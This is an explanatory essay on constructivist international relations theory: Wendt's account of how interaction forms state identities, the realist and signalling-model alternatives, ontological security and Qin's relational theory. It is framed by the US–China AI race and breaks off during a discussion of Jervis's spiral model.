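# How interaction shapes state intentions: the constructivist account and the US–China AI race

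## Anarchy, intentions and where constructivism came from

Constructivism is an approach to international relations, the academic study of how states deal with one another. Constructivists hold that much of what states want, and much of what they fear in each other, comes from those dealings. The approach took shape in the late 1980s as a criticism of theories that take states' aims as given. The disagreement matters in practice when, for example, a government learns that a foreign state is building up a powerful technology with both civilian and military uses and wants to know what that state intends to do with it. The foreign state may already have settled intentions, which good intelligence could in principle uncover. Or its intentions may not be fully formed, because they depend partly on how the first government reacts, how the foreign state interprets that reaction, and what each comes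 to expect of the other.

### The basic terms

Anarchy, in this literature, means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them. A company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but a state has no court that can compel a neighbour to honour an arms treaty, and no police to call if the neighbour invades. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, stresses that the term describes how the system is arranged and does not itself imply disorder or conflict.

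Capability is what a state can do, and intention is what it aims to do towards another state. The two can differ greatly. Britain has missiles that could destroy American cities, but Wendt (1992) points out in *Anarchy is what States Make of it* that these missiles do not mean to the United States what Soviet missiles did.

An interest is what a state wants, and its intentions follow from its interests. A state that imports most of its oil by sea has an interest in open sea lanes. It might therefore intend to escort tankers or to seize the strait they pass through, depending on how its government sees the situation. Identity is a state's relatively stable understanding of who it is in relation to others. Wendt's examples include "imperial power" and "leader of the free world", and a state may hold several identities at once. Constructivists argue that a state's interests depend on its identity.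 A government that sees its country as the leader of an alliance will treat an attack on a distant ally as its own concern, while one that sees its country as neutral may not.

The last term is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Suppose a government that fears invasion moves tanks to its border. The neighbour cannot tell that the move is defensive and calls up its reserves, which the first government takes as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither side wanted a fight. Constructivists and their opponents agree that such spirals happen, but disagree about whether states are bound to start out in one.

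### How structural realists get from anarchy to competition

Realists have long described international politics as a struggle for power. Earlier realists, such as Hans Morgenthau, attributed the struggle to human nature. Structural realists, whose founding text is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), attribute it to the situation states are in.

*Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009) summarises Waltz's theory as starting from just two assumptions: states are the main actors in an anarchic system, and their primary motive is to survive. Waltz deduces that states will care greatly about their place in the balance of power. They would like to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals, but their first concern is that nobody gains at their expense. When one state grows too strong, the others balance against it by arming themselves or forming an alliance.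 Attempts to dominate a region therefore tend to end badly, as they did for Germany and Japan in the twentieth century. Waltz does not assume that governments are rational, and in this account many behave foolishly and usually suffer for it.

Mearsheimer's own version, set out in the 1994 article, has five assumptions. The system is anarchic; every state has some capacity to hurt others; no state can be certain of another's intentions; states want above all to survive; and they think strategically about how to do so. None of these assumptions implies competition on its own, and survival is a purely defensive aim, but together they push states to compete. A state that cannot rule out an attack and has nobody to call for help has reason to fear its neighbours and to rely on itself, since an ally may later become an enemy. Because no state can measure the danger exactly, each state reasons that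 its safest course is to maximise its power relative to the others.

Mearsheimer accepts that states in such a world still cooperate, as the superpowers did when they signed Cold War arms control agreements. But each must worry that the other will gain more from a bargain or cheat on it. In military matters, successful cheating can quickly shift the balance of power.

Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about how much power a prudent state should seek. Waltz thinks that too much power provokes other states to form a coalition, a position often called defensive realism. Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, thinks that any state would ideally dominate the system. The difference matters for policy but less for the question of intentions, because in both versions states that want only to be safe can end up in serious competition. Mearsheimer accepts that a given state may be reliably peaceful, and that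 a peaceful state may turn hostile. In either case, the state's underlying motive is survival, and other states can't be sure of its intentions.

In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) still treats great-power competition as endemic to the modern state system, and traces it over 226 years. According to the summary in India's World's piece of the same title, he calls US–China rivalry the most important feature of the present distribution of power and argues that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

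### Reassurance by costly signals

Some theorists who share many of these premises are more hopeful. In *Realists as Optimists*, published in the same issue of *International Security* as Mearsheimer's article, Charles Glaser argued that a state seeking only security can often serve itself best by cooperating. For example, it might accept limits on offensive weapons that a state bent on conquest would refuse.

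The reasoning depends on what economists call a costly signal. A hostile government can profess peace as easily as a friendly one, but a government planning a surprise attack would badly want to keep the forces it needs for one. If a state cuts those forces so deeply that only a peaceful state would do the same, the other side can learn something about its intentions.

Kydd (2000) developed this idea into a formal model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. In the model, two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. Taking such a risk then reveals something about a state's intentions, but it carries no information if both kinds of state would run the same risks. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the debate, a useful signal must be risky enough for others to believe it, but not so risky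 that a peaceful state dare not send it. Optimists think such signals should generally be available, while offensive realists think states must assume the worst about each other anyway. Yoder and Haynes also noted how little empirical work existed on reassurance between states, so much of this debate had relied on theoretical models.

In game theory, a player's type is a hidden, fixed characteristic, such as being hostile or seeking only security. Reassurance theorists ask how one state can discover another's type. They are more optimistic than Mearsheimer that this is possible, but they still treat the type as set before the first signal.

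In *What Makes the World Hang Together*, a survey of the constructivist challenge, Ruggie (1998) compares this way of theorising to Newtonian mechanics. Newton's laws describe how bodies move once the forces are known, but not what forces exist. Ruggie suggests that replacing "forces" with "interests" gives mainstream international relations theory. A theorist who holds interests constant can derive clear predictions from them, but has no account of how states acquired those interests or how they might change.

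### The sociological roots

Sociologists had studied a similar problem among people, rather than states, for decades. In *Mind, Self and Society* (1934), George Herbert Mead argued that people acquire a sense of self by learning to see themselves from the standpoint of others. Herbert Blumer developed this into symbolic interactionism. Wendt takes two principles from Blumer: people act towards things, including other people, according to what those things mean to them, and these meanings arise from interaction.

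Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966) added an account of how such meanings become fixed. Two people who deal with each other repeatedly begin to sort each other's behaviour into expected kinds. Over time these expectations become an institution, which newcomers take to be a plain fact about the world. Wendt gives the example of a university. It seems quite solid to a student, with its rules and penalties, but if everyone forgot what a university was, professors would lose their powers over students.

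Ruggie traces constructivism further back, to Émile Durkheim and Max Weber, and borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. Searle uses the term "social facts" for things that exist only because people agree that they do, such as money, property rights and sovereignty, unlike rivers and bullets, which exist regardless. On a constructivist view, enmity between states is also a social fact, so a missile is a physical object, but its status as an enemy's missile depends on people's agreement.

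The approach existed before it was called constructivism. Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of international institutions, had called its scholars "reflectivist". Nicholas Onuf used "constructivism" in *World of Our Making* (1989), and Ruggie believes that no one in the field may have used the label earlier. Wendt says he adopted Onuf's term partly to reduce the group's image problem.

By then Wendt had published "The Agent-Structure Problem in International Relations Theory" (1987), which drew on the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. Giddens had argued that social structures constrain what people do and persist only because people's actions keep reproducing them. Wendt applied this idea to states and the international system. If the system shapes states and states also remake the system, a theory that takes either one as its fixed starting point will miss half of the process.

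### Canada, Cuba and what anarchy leaves open

In the 1992 article, Wendt turned this into a direct attack on Waltz. He accepts that states now live in a competitive world where each looks after itself, but disputes Waltz's explanation. Waltz's picture of the system contains, in effect, anarchy and a distribution of capabilities, and Wendt argues that these predict very little on their own. In his view, they do not determine whether two states will be friends or enemies, whether they will recognise each other's sovereignty, or whether either wants to overturn the existing order.

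Wendt's best-known illustration compares Canada and Cuba. Both are close to the United States and far weaker than it, so their structural positions are similar, but American military power means something different to each of them. An explanation of the difference has to include what each government has come to understand about the United States and its own relationship with it, which Wendt calls the distribution of knowledge.

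The comparison between Canada and Cuba is a persuasive argument against explaining threats by capability alone. It is a weaker argument against the reassurance theorists, who could say that Canadians and Cubans have seen the United States behave differently towards them and have drawn sensible conclusions about its intentions. On that reading, history has revealed American intentions. Wendt must also show that history helped to form those intentions and the interests behind them, which the comparison cannot establish by itself. He supports this claim with a model in which two states with no shared past develop their ideas of each other, and of themselves, through successive gestures and responses.

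The claim is also more moderate than the article's title suggests. In Wendt's account, a state already has a governing apparatus and a desire to survive before it has any contact with other states. It does not yet have a settled idea of what survival requires, and in particular whether other states' security counts for or against its own. Wendt also admits that treating states as persons is only suggestive. A full theory would have to draw on the psychology of groups and the study of organisations, and in the 1992 article he deliberately sets domestic politics aside while he examines what follows from anarchy. This is a large omission, since governments change hands and ministries disagree.

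### The end of the Cold War

Such arguments might have stayed at the edge of the field if the Cold War had not ended while scholars were making them. Wendt's article appeared in the spring of 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union had faded faster than their arsenals, which were still enormous. Wendt wrote that if the two powers decide they are no longer enemies, the Cold War is over. He added that both then seemed unsure what their interests were, because they had defined themselves against each other for so long.

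This was awkward for theories that assume fixed interests. Ruggie cites Robert Herman's study of the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, which argues that policy changed because a shift in identity led Soviet leaders to recalculate their interests. He also cites Thomas Berger's work on Germany and Japan, where opposition to militarism became part of how both nations saw themselves after 1945. Ruggie concedes that outside pressure may have produced the first changes in behaviour in all these cases. Constructivists claim that something deeper changed afterwards, so that the new behaviour no longer depended on the pressure.

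Realists were not persuaded. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz agreed that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed, but asked what kind of change would transform the international system so deeply. The Soviet collapse removed one great power, but the remaining states still had no authority above them. The Soviet case also does not clearly favour the constructivists over the reassurance theorists. Herman describes Gorbachev as leading a state whose interests were changing, whereas Kydd describes him as using costly signals to reassure a West that could not see his intentions. Both accounts may be partly right, and the published record of Soviet concessions fits either.

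Ruggie acknowledged that constructivism was not yet a fully developed theory and described it as an approach to studying international relations. But it raised a question that the older theories had left out, and that question now arises over AI. American officials and companies often describe AI development as a race with China that one side must win. Because the same system may serve a hospital or an army, a rival can infer little about intentions from capability alone. Structural realists would expect the two powers to compete over AI whatever anyone called it, while constructivists would expect that governments acting on the idea of a race may help create the hostility they anticipate.

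## How repeated interaction makes states enemies, rivals or friends

Constructivists need a mechanism to show that states' dealings with each other help form their intentions as well as reveal them. Wendt proposed one in 1992 and drew it as a five-step diagram. The left side shows two states, A and B, with their identities and interests, and between them any expectations they already share. The right side shows a single exchange between the two.

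The exchange starts with a stimulus that calls for action by A (step 1). A interprets the situation (2) and acts on that interpretation (3). B interprets A's action and forms its own view of the situation (4), then acts (5). Suppose that A's radar picks up B's aircraft near the border. A's government may take them for a lost patrol and telephone B's capital, or take them for a test of its defences and send up fighters. If it sends fighters, B's government has to decide whether they are a routine precaution or a threat, and it responds accordingly.

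A realist could accept everything so far. The arrow from B's action back to the left of the diagram represents Wendt's own claim. Each exchange slightly changes what the two states expect of each other in the next one. Wendt argues that if many exchanges go the same way, they also change how each state sees itself and what it wants.

### Ego and Alter meet for the first time

Real states nearly always have some history with each other, which makes it hard to tell whether anarchy or experience has made them hostile. Wendt therefore imagines two states with no shared history. He calls them Ego and Alter, the sociologists' names for the party who acts first and the party who responds. Each wants to survive and has some military strength, but neither has any inner drive towards power, glory or conquest.

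Realists would probably advise Ego and Alter to assume the worst, because a mistake could be fatal. Wendt answers that fatal mistakes are also possible between people who live under a government, and that no society could function if its members always acted on the worst possibility. People mostly act on probabilities, which Ego and Alter cannot estimate until one of them acts.

Ego therefore makes what Mead called a gesture, such as advancing, retreating, brandishing its weapons or laying them down. The gesture expresses how Ego is prepared to deal with Alter, but Alter has to infer this, or make what psychologists call an attribution. Alter can judge partly from the gesture's physical features, such as its direction, the numbers involved and the immediate damage, and partly from what Alter itself would intend by making the same gesture.

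Alter can only answer that question if it already has some purposes and habits. Wendt acknowledges this more openly in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), where he writes that Ego and Alter bring basic needs to the encounter, along with some idea of who they are, which they acquired in earlier dealings with others. For states, he lists these needs as physical security, autonomy, economic well-being and collective self-esteem. A state that arrives as a trader needs somebody to trade with, and one that arrives as a conqueror needs somebody to conquer, so each assigns the other a role before they interact.

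The 1992 article's best-known illustration is first contact with aliens. Wendt thinks that people would be highly alert but would not assume an attack was coming, if only to avoid making an immediate enemy of a dangerous visitor. If the aliens appeared with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would see a threat and respond accordingly. If they came in one ship with what seemed to be a message of peace, people would probably feel reassured and try to reassure them in return, though the aliens might not understand the attempt.

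The example persuasively illustrates that people do not treat every unknown power as an enemy. It is less helpful in explaining where intentions come from, because aliens who destroyed New York would presumably have intended to do so before they arrived. The same is true of many first contacts on Earth. In his 1999 book, Wendt attributes the violence of the Huns' attacks on Rome and the European conquest of the Americas to the ideas that the newcomers brought with them. He argues that anarchy did not require this violence and that conquistadors with different ideas would have behaved differently. He may well be right, but in these cases the intentions existed before the interaction.

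### What repetition adds

In Wendt's theory, the first exchange therefore matters less than those that follow. After one round, each side has a tentative and possibly mistaken expectation of how the other will behave. Ego acts on that expectation, Alter responds, and their knowledge of each other grows. Wendt calls the mechanism reinforcement: interaction rewards a state for holding certain ideas about the other and discourages it from holding different ones. A government that expects treachery and meets with it will hold the belief more firmly, while one that repeatedly meets with restraint instead is spending on defences it may not need and has some reason to reconsider.

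After enough rounds, these expectations settle into the mutual sorting that Berger and Luckmann described, and Wendt borrows their term for it, "reciprocal typifications".

Besides shaping these expectations about the other party, interaction shapes how a state sees itself, according to the mirror theory of identity. Wendt extends the symbolic interactionists' "looking-glass self" to states, arguing that a state's idea of itself, like a person's, comes to reflect how important others treat it. A state can come to regard its neighbours' security as part of its own if they show concern for its security, but it can hardly do so if they treat it as something to use or to seize. Two governments that keep threatening each other will each learn to think of themselves as alone in the world, and of the other's losses as their own gains.

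In the 1999 book, Wendt calls this process "reflected appraisals", another term from sociology, and gives power a larger role in it. The stronger party can reward behaviour that fits its view of the situation and punish behaviour that doesn't, so the two sides' ideas tend to converge on those of the stronger. He quotes the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who described power as "the ability to afford not to learn". When Columbus reached the Americas, for example, he cast the people he met as savages in need of Christianity. They rejected that role, but Europeans eventually imposed it by force. The kind of power that matters depends on the relationship, however, and nuclear weapons may be of little use to a state looking for a trading partner.

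The theory is most open to challenge where it infers a change in identity from a change in behaviour. A state that arms itself after an attack has changed its conduct, but it may still want what it wanted before. To show that mirroring had taken place, a researcher would need evidence that the state's wants had changed, for example that it went on seeking its neighbour's loss after the danger had passed. Wendt accepts that whether such a change has occurred is an empirical question in each case. Game theorists can also describe states that learn about each other, though they usually hold the states' wants constant. Wendt regards their models as adequate where interaction has not changed those wants.

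In the 1992 article, Wendt calls the mirror theory crude because it describes how identities might form but does not explain why so many states have ended up caring only for themselves. So he adds the possibility of a predator, a single aggressive state whose attacks force the others to see to their own defence.

### From security systems to cultures

Repeated interaction can produce different kinds of system, which Wendt classified in 1992 by how states regard each other's security. In a competitive system, each state treats another's gain as its own loss. It infers intentions from capabilities and worries about its relative position, much as structural realists describe. At the extreme, states can hardly act together, because each must constantly fear betrayal. In an individualistic system, states are indifferent to each other's security. They care about how much they gain themselves, so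 they cooperate more easily, though some will leave the work to others. In a cooperative system, states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all.

All of these can exist without any authority above states. They can also exist side by side, since a state may compete with one neighbour and feel solidarity with another.

By 1999 Wendt had turned this range into three "cultures of anarchy" and shifted the emphasis from states' attitudes to the roles they occupy. He named the cultures after Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Immanuel Kant, adapting labels from the British scholar Martin Wight. He did not mean them as close readings of the philosophers. Each culture centres on one role, which he defines by what states expect of each other regarding violence.

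| Culture | Role | What each state expects of the other | Typical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian | Enemy | No respect for its right to exist, and no limits on violence | Frequent war, destruction of weak states, little room for neutrality |
| Lockean | Rival | Respect for its sovereignty, but force in some disputes | Limited wars, survival of weak states, accepted neutrality |
| Kantian | Friend | No war between them, and help against outside attackers | Disputes settled by negotiation or courts, common defence |

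In Wendt's scheme, an enemy is a state that seeks to abolish the other. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but neither was trying to do this, so Wendt would class them as rivals. A state that faces an enemy has few options. It tends to plan for the worst, discount friendly gestures and judge the other side mainly by its weapons. It may try to destroy its enemy even if it would rather have left things as they were. The other state sees this behaviour and draws the same conclusions, so each gives the other good reason to continue.

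Military strength still matters to rivals because they sometimes fight, but neither expects the other to destroy it, so each can give more weight to the future and worry less about small losses of position than enemies can. Friends rule out war with each other. Wendt points out that the United States, though far stronger, does not consider using force to get its way in disputes with Canada over fishing, trade and the environment. He also distinguishes friends, who expect their relationship to last, from allies, who help each other against a common threat and expect the arrangement to end at some point.

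A role in this sense is a position, and it can outlast the beliefs of any particular leader. In the chapter *Three cultures of anarchy*, Wendt compares it to the American presidency, which Bill Clinton held at the time and which would still exist after he left. Once enough states treat each other as enemies, the system passes a tipping point and states come to expect enmity as the norm. A newcomer will then treat the others as enemies because that is how states behave, without waiting to see what any of them does. This adds an important point to the story of Ego and Alter, that two states can become enemies without much of a quarrel of their own.

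Wendt believes the modern states system has been mainly Lockean for several centuries. His evidence is that states now rarely die. He cites the sociologist David Strang, who found that since 1415 the states that European powers recognised as sovereign have survived at a much higher rate than those they did not recognise. Monaco and Singapore flourish, though they are weaker in relative terms than the Aztec and Inca empires were. When Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990, a large coalition reversed the conquest, and Wendt thinks most of the coalition's members had no selfish stake in the outcome.

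These facts fit his account, but they do not isolate the effect of recognition. European powers may have been more willing to recognise states that were hard to conquer, which would produce the same pattern. That explanation works less well for very small states such as Monaco, whose survival clearly depended partly on their neighbours' restraint.

Wendt's account of how a system moves from one culture to another is also more speculative than his description of the cultures. Suganami (2002), in *On Wendt's philosophy*, notes that Wendt does not explain how enmity turns into rivalry, and that his path from rivalry to friendship is a set of hypothetical sketches that he does not apply to any particular case. Suganami is also troubled that inequality of power and cultural diversity hardly feature in the account, but he finds the hypotheses plausible enough to deserve historical case studies.

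### Force, self-interest and legitimacy

Two states may behave as rivals for different reasons. Wendt distinguishes three degrees to which a state can internalize a culture, that is, make the culture's norms part of its own thinking. A state may follow a norm because others force it to, because doing so serves its interests, or because it accepts the norm as legitimate. Wendt argues that the culture has shaped what the state wants only in the third case.

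Only superior force stopped Napoleon and Hitler from conquering more states. A state that follows the norm against conquest only because it is forced to will break it as soon as the pressure lifts. A state that complies out of self-interest doesn't need to be forced, but it keeps reassessing whether compliance benefits it and will break the norm when compliance no longer does. A state that accepts the norm as legitimate no longer considers conquest an option. It will comply more reliably than the others and resist attempts to change the norm.

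Wendt's example of legitimacy is that the United States does not conquer the Bahamas. No other state could stop an invasion, so he rules out force as the explanation. He also doubts that anyone in Washington has ever calculated whether invading would be worthwhile. An American official could show that it would not be, because it would damage the country's reputation and the United States already gets most of what it could want from the islands through trade. Wendt adds that ideas about what is worthwhile vary with culture, since the United States once considered it worthwhile to conquer Native Americans.

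It illustrates the difference well but is weaker as proof. If officials once decided that conquest was not in their state's interest, and their successors never had reason to reconsider, those successors would behave exactly like officials who think conquest is wrong. The two groups would behave differently only if conquest became easy and profitable.

How deeply states have internalized a culture is a separate matter from how peaceful it is. Fear of nuclear war might keep the peace among states that would otherwise attack each other, giving some of the results of a Kantian culture without friendship. Conversely, states can come to see enmity as legitimate and value it, even though destroying the enemy would end the relationship. Wendt argues that this can happen where neither side is strong enough to destroy the other. The fight may then become a source of pride and purpose, and some groups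 will have a stake in its continuing. He mentions the suggestion that the American and Soviet militaries shared an interest in prolonging the Cold War because both benefited from it.

A violent relationship may therefore be easier to change than a settled one. If states behave as enemies only because they feel forced to, removing the pressure might be enough, but it will not be if they have come to believe in their enmity. Wendt remarks that realists should expect cultural change to be easy, because they think shared ideas count for little, and that constructivists should expect it to be hard.

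He expects states to internalize a culture more deeply as time passes and its practices become habits. This need not lead to peace, since time can entrench bad norms as well as good ones. But he thinks states that have gained a right to sovereignty, or to freedom from attack, will be reluctant to give it up, so they are unlikely to go from friends back to enemies without a severe outside shock.

### Why enmity can outlast its causes

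Wendt argued in 1992 that a socially constructed system can still be hard to change. An established system rewards states that conform to it and punishes those that don't. A state that disarms while its neighbours remain hostile may not survive long enough for others to follow its example. In his 1999 book, he adds that even if two states change their relationship, the wider system may stay the same. France and Germany have overcome their rivalry, but other great powers would have to do the same before rivalry stopped being the normal expectation.

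States are also committed to their roles. A government that has spent decades opposing an enemy has made promises to voters and allies, and would face consequences for breaking them. Its officials may also find a change of role disturbing, because it upsets their beliefs about the world and their own country. The more a role matters to a state, the more strongly the state resists changing it. Wendt thought the United States would defend its identity as "leader of anticommunist crusades" more stubbornly than its identity as a promoter of human rights.

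A state may be unable to leave a role even when it wants to, because the other side keeps it in that role. Wendt gives the Arab–Israeli conflict as an example of a relationship so close that neither party can simply choose to see itself differently.

Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, takes the argument about commitment considerably further. She uses "ontological security" to mean security of the self, as distinct from physical safety. She argues that states, like people, obtain it by making their relationships with important others routine, and that they become attached to those relationships as a result.

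Mitzen suggests that states caught in a security dilemma may not want to escape it, whereas realists hold that they want to but that uncertainty prevents them. In her account, even a dangerous routine gives a state a sense of who it is, so a state that seeks security rationally could become attached to a conflict. She allows that some states hold to their routines rigidly while others can reflect on them.

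Inspections, military hotlines and the kind of costly signals Kydd analysed give each side better information, so they should help if uncertainty keeps two states in conflict. Better information won't be enough if the states are attached to the conflict. Evidence that the rival is harmless might even be unwelcome, and the two states would need another settled relationship to replace the old one.

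The two cases are hard to tell apart because a state that competes from attachment behaves much like one that competes from fear, and officials will give fear as their reason in both cases. Stronger evidence of attachment would be a government turning down a settlement that its own advisers privately considered safe.

Scholars have embraced the idea of ontological security, but they also have doubts about it. Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, observe that research on it has grown very quickly since the early 2000s but seems to have reached an impasse. Browning and Joenniemi, in *Ontological Security, Self-Articulation and the Securitization of Identity*, welcome the new explanations of conflict it has made possible but argue that scholars have so far applied it too narrowly. It is also unclear whether states have this need at all.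 Wendt's 1999 book lists ontological security as a basic need of human beings but not of states.

### Starting from relationships

Wendt's account begins with two separate states that then come into contact. Qin Yaqing, one of China's leading international relations theorists, objects to this starting point. In *A Relational Theory of World Politics* (2018), he argues that most Western theories, constructivism included, treat states as independent units and add relationships afterwards. Drawing on Confucian thought, he puts relationships first. In his view, an actor always exists within a web of relationships, and it works out who it is and what it should do by considering where it stands towards the others. It may therefore be rational to answer the same request differently depending on whether it comes from an old friend or a stranger.

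Qin also draws on the Chinese tradition of yin and yang, in which two opposites depend on each other and each contains something of the other. He contrasts this with a Western habit of treating opposites as contradictions in which one side must win. In his view, differences between two states need not make them adversaries, and harmony is as natural between them as conflict.

Wendt partly agrees. His 1999 book describes modern states as "possessive" individuals that regard sovereignty as their own achievement and forget how far it depends on recognition by others. He mentions feminist scholars who have proposed a more relational idea of sovereignty, under which rivalry might be less intense, but leaves open how this would differ from a well-established Kantian culture. He also insists that a state exists in some basic form before it deals with any other state, a starting point Qin would not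 accept.

The disagreement affects what a researcher looks for. Someone following Wendt would ask when and how two states came to see each other as enemies, and might look for a turning point. Someone following Qin would study how the two have managed a relationship that was there all along, including their ties to third parties. Qin's approach seems closer to most real cases, since states hardly ever begin with no relationship. But it is harder to test, because if a relationship partly defines the states within it, a researcher cannot easily separate its effect on them from their effect on it.

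### Whether a state can have a self

This account requires states to interpret gestures, learn from experience and form ideas of themselves, and critics object that only human beings can do these things. The objection is serious because the mirror theory comes from the study of people, and its claims about a child among adults may not apply to a government with several million employees.

In the 1999 book Wendt answers the objection in a passage headed "States are people too". He asks the reader to imagine someone on 21 June 1941 who believed that the German state intended to invade the Soviet Union the next day. That person would have correctly predicted the behaviour of millions of individuals. Wendt argues that it would be a miracle if such accurate predictions came from an idea that referred to nothing real.

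He then explains that a state can act because its members share an idea of it as a collective body and have rules that make cooperation routine and allow some people to act in its name. A soldier who kills in battle, for example, is usually carrying out an act of the state, and others do not hold the soldier personally responsible. The state also outlasts its governments. If Bob Dole had beaten Bill Clinton in 1996, the United States would have had a different government but would have remained the same state.

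Suganami accepts that states exist as social institutions, because people treat them as an important part of their world. But he thinks that a state with intentions is only a useful fiction, and that it was useful in June 1941 because Nazi Germany was then extremely effective at carrying out Hitler's decisions. Wendt had joked that a man who refused to pay taxes because the state was a fiction would soon feel its reality. Suganami replies that a sensible sceptic would pay the taxes without changing his mind.

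Wendt returned to the question in *The state as person in international theory* (2004), and Lomas replied in *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005). Lomas argues that Wendt sets up a false choice between reducing states to their individual members and granting them a thin kind of personhood. He doubts that any real state is the perfect collective agent Wendt describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect if it existed.

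Others give a practical defence of treating the state as a person. Krolikowski (2008), in *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism*, finds that theorists of ontological security often justify this assumption on the grounds that it generates hypotheses that the evidence supports. They reason like the economist Milton Friedman, who held that economists should judge an assumption by the predictions it yields. Krolikowski is sceptical, and uses Chinese nationalism to examine the assumption.

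Wendt concedes that comparing states to people has limits. States are less unified than individuals, and one ministry may not know what another is doing. They can also divide or merge, as Czechoslovakia and the two Germanys did. Wendt thinks a state's intentions may be easier to read than a person's, because much of its thinking takes place in public debates and written documents. But he acknowledges that officials contradict each other and governments keep secrets.

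Realists can't make much use of the objection, because they too write of states that fear, calculate and want to survive. But it is a bigger problem for constructivists. A theory that only predicts behaviour can treat the state as a convenient fiction, while the mirror theory and Mitzen's argument both need something that can acquire a self and keep it. The most modest version of the constructivist account would locate that self in people and institutions. Officials learn to see another country as an enemy, write that view into plans and training, and pass it on to their successors, while politicians and newspapers pass a similar view on to the public. Researchers can check whether this has happened in a given country and who there disagreed.

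## Fixed types and constructed roles: two accounts of an intention

Suppose a government treats a neighbour as hostile for ten years, and by the end the neighbour is arming quickly and calls the government its enemy. A reassurance theorist and a constructivist could agree about every event in those ten years and still disagree about how to explain the neighbour's behaviour. The neighbour may have been hostile all along, it may have wanted only safety throughout and armed out of fear, or the ten years may have given it new aims. The difference matters for the government's policy, because a frightened neighbour may respond to reassurance and one with new aims may not.

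### What a signalling model holds fixed

In a signalling model, "nature" assigns each state its type, so the model does not explain where the type came from. A rival begins with a prior, its initial estimate of the chance that the state is hostile, and revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rival may guess the type correctly, but its guess does not change the type.

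In his 1999 book, Wendt argues that states' ideas about each other also assign them roles. Who Alter is in the relationship depends partly on who Ego takes it to be, and vice versa. Wendt compares this to holding an office. Smith can call herself the President, but she is not the President unless other people share the idea.

The claim covers only who Alter is in its dealings with Ego. Ego's opinion cannot change the size of Alter's population or the range of its missiles.

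Wendt makes the same complaint about research on misperception in foreign policy, which scholars often see as the opposite of rational choice theory because it studies leaders' mistakes. He calls this research a "sociology of error" because a scholar who asks why one government misread another assumes there was a fact about the other government to get right, and that this fact did not depend on how the first government interpreted it.

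### Causing an interest and constituting a role

Wendt makes two claims here, and they need different evidence. His causal claim, which the story of Ego and Alter illustrates, is that interaction changes interests over time. He borrows the political scientist Joseph Nye's distinction between simple learning, in which a state finds better ways to get what it already wants, and complex learning, in which it comes to want different things. Rationalist models usually allow only simple learning. Wendt adds that stable interests need explaining too, since continued interaction may keep them stable.

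His constitutive claim is that a role exists only as something the parties share. It does not describe a change over time. Nobody can be a master without a slave, whatever he thinks of himself, but it would be odd to say that slaves cause masters. A cause must come before its effect and exist independently of it, and neither is true of masters and slaves.

To apply this to states, Wendt imagines two international systems, each with one dominant power. In both, the dominant power gives weak states military aid, bars them from certain alliances and interferes in their politics, and it sincerely believes it has the right to do so. The weak states accept that right in one system and reject it in the other. The dominant power is a hegemon only where they accept it, and elsewhere it is a bully that must force or bribe other states to cooperate.

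The example explains the constitutive claim well, but also shows how closely the two claims are connected in practice. The weak states' opinion settles what the dominant power is, and it also makes that power's policies easier or harder to carry out. A sceptic could accept the second effect, which is causal, and regard the first as a matter of wording.

Unlike master and slave, two enemies hold the same position towards each other, so a state takes up the role partly by treating its enemy as its enemy treats it. But Wendt accepts that some threats are real whatever anyone thinks of them. The Nazis really did threaten the Jews' existence, while the threat they saw in the Jews was imaginary. A government that secretly plans to destroy its neighbour already has a hostile intention, even if the neighbour suspects nothing. The constitutive claim is about the relationship of enmity, and it cannot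 explain every hostile aim.

### Three readings of the same claim

The claim that treating a rival as hostile makes it hostile has three possible readings. On the conduct reading, hostile treatment changes what the rival does but not its aims. On the interest reading, it changes what the rival wants. On the role reading, being treated as an enemy and responding as one are part of what makes the rival an enemy. All three could be true of the same relationship.

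The line between conduct and interest depends on what counts as an aim. Wendt uses the political scientist Robert Powell's distinction between preferences over outcomes and preferences over strategies. A government that wants secure borders may prefer a small army in quiet years and a large one in dangerous years, changing its preferred strategy while still wanting the same outcome.

Suppose state B comes to hope that state A's AI industry will fail. If B hopes so only because a weaker A would be less dangerous, the conduct reading is enough to explain this hope. The interest reading applies only if B wants the failure for its own sake.

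On the role reading, no time passes between the treatment and the result. Two people are engaged as soon as both have agreed to marry, and no fact about either of them alone makes them engaged. Similarly, on this reading, A and B become enemies once A treats B as an enemy and B responds as one.

### Why a spiral needs no change of aims

Robert Jervis's spiral model, the best-known theory of how mutual fear escalates, belongs with the conduct reading. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains the logic with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch the stag. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, but then the others get nothing. A hunter who suspects that a companion may leave has a reason to leave first, and if he says so, he gives the others the same reason.

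In the international version, the stag is mutual disarmament and the rabbit is an arsenal. The worst outcome for a state is to be disarmed while its rival is armed. Both states may prefer mutual disarmament to everything else and know that they share this preference, yet still arm. Losing confidence in its rival is enough to change a state's best move, even though its preferences stay the same. When it arms out of doubt, it gives its rival more reason to doubt it.

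Jervis found officials reasoning much this way. A British army memorandum of 1903 discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It compared a British line alone, a Russian line alone and a line on each side, and recommended building. If Russia built as well, Britain would have spent a good deal of money but otherwise be no worse off, while a Russian line alone would leave it much worse off. The memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

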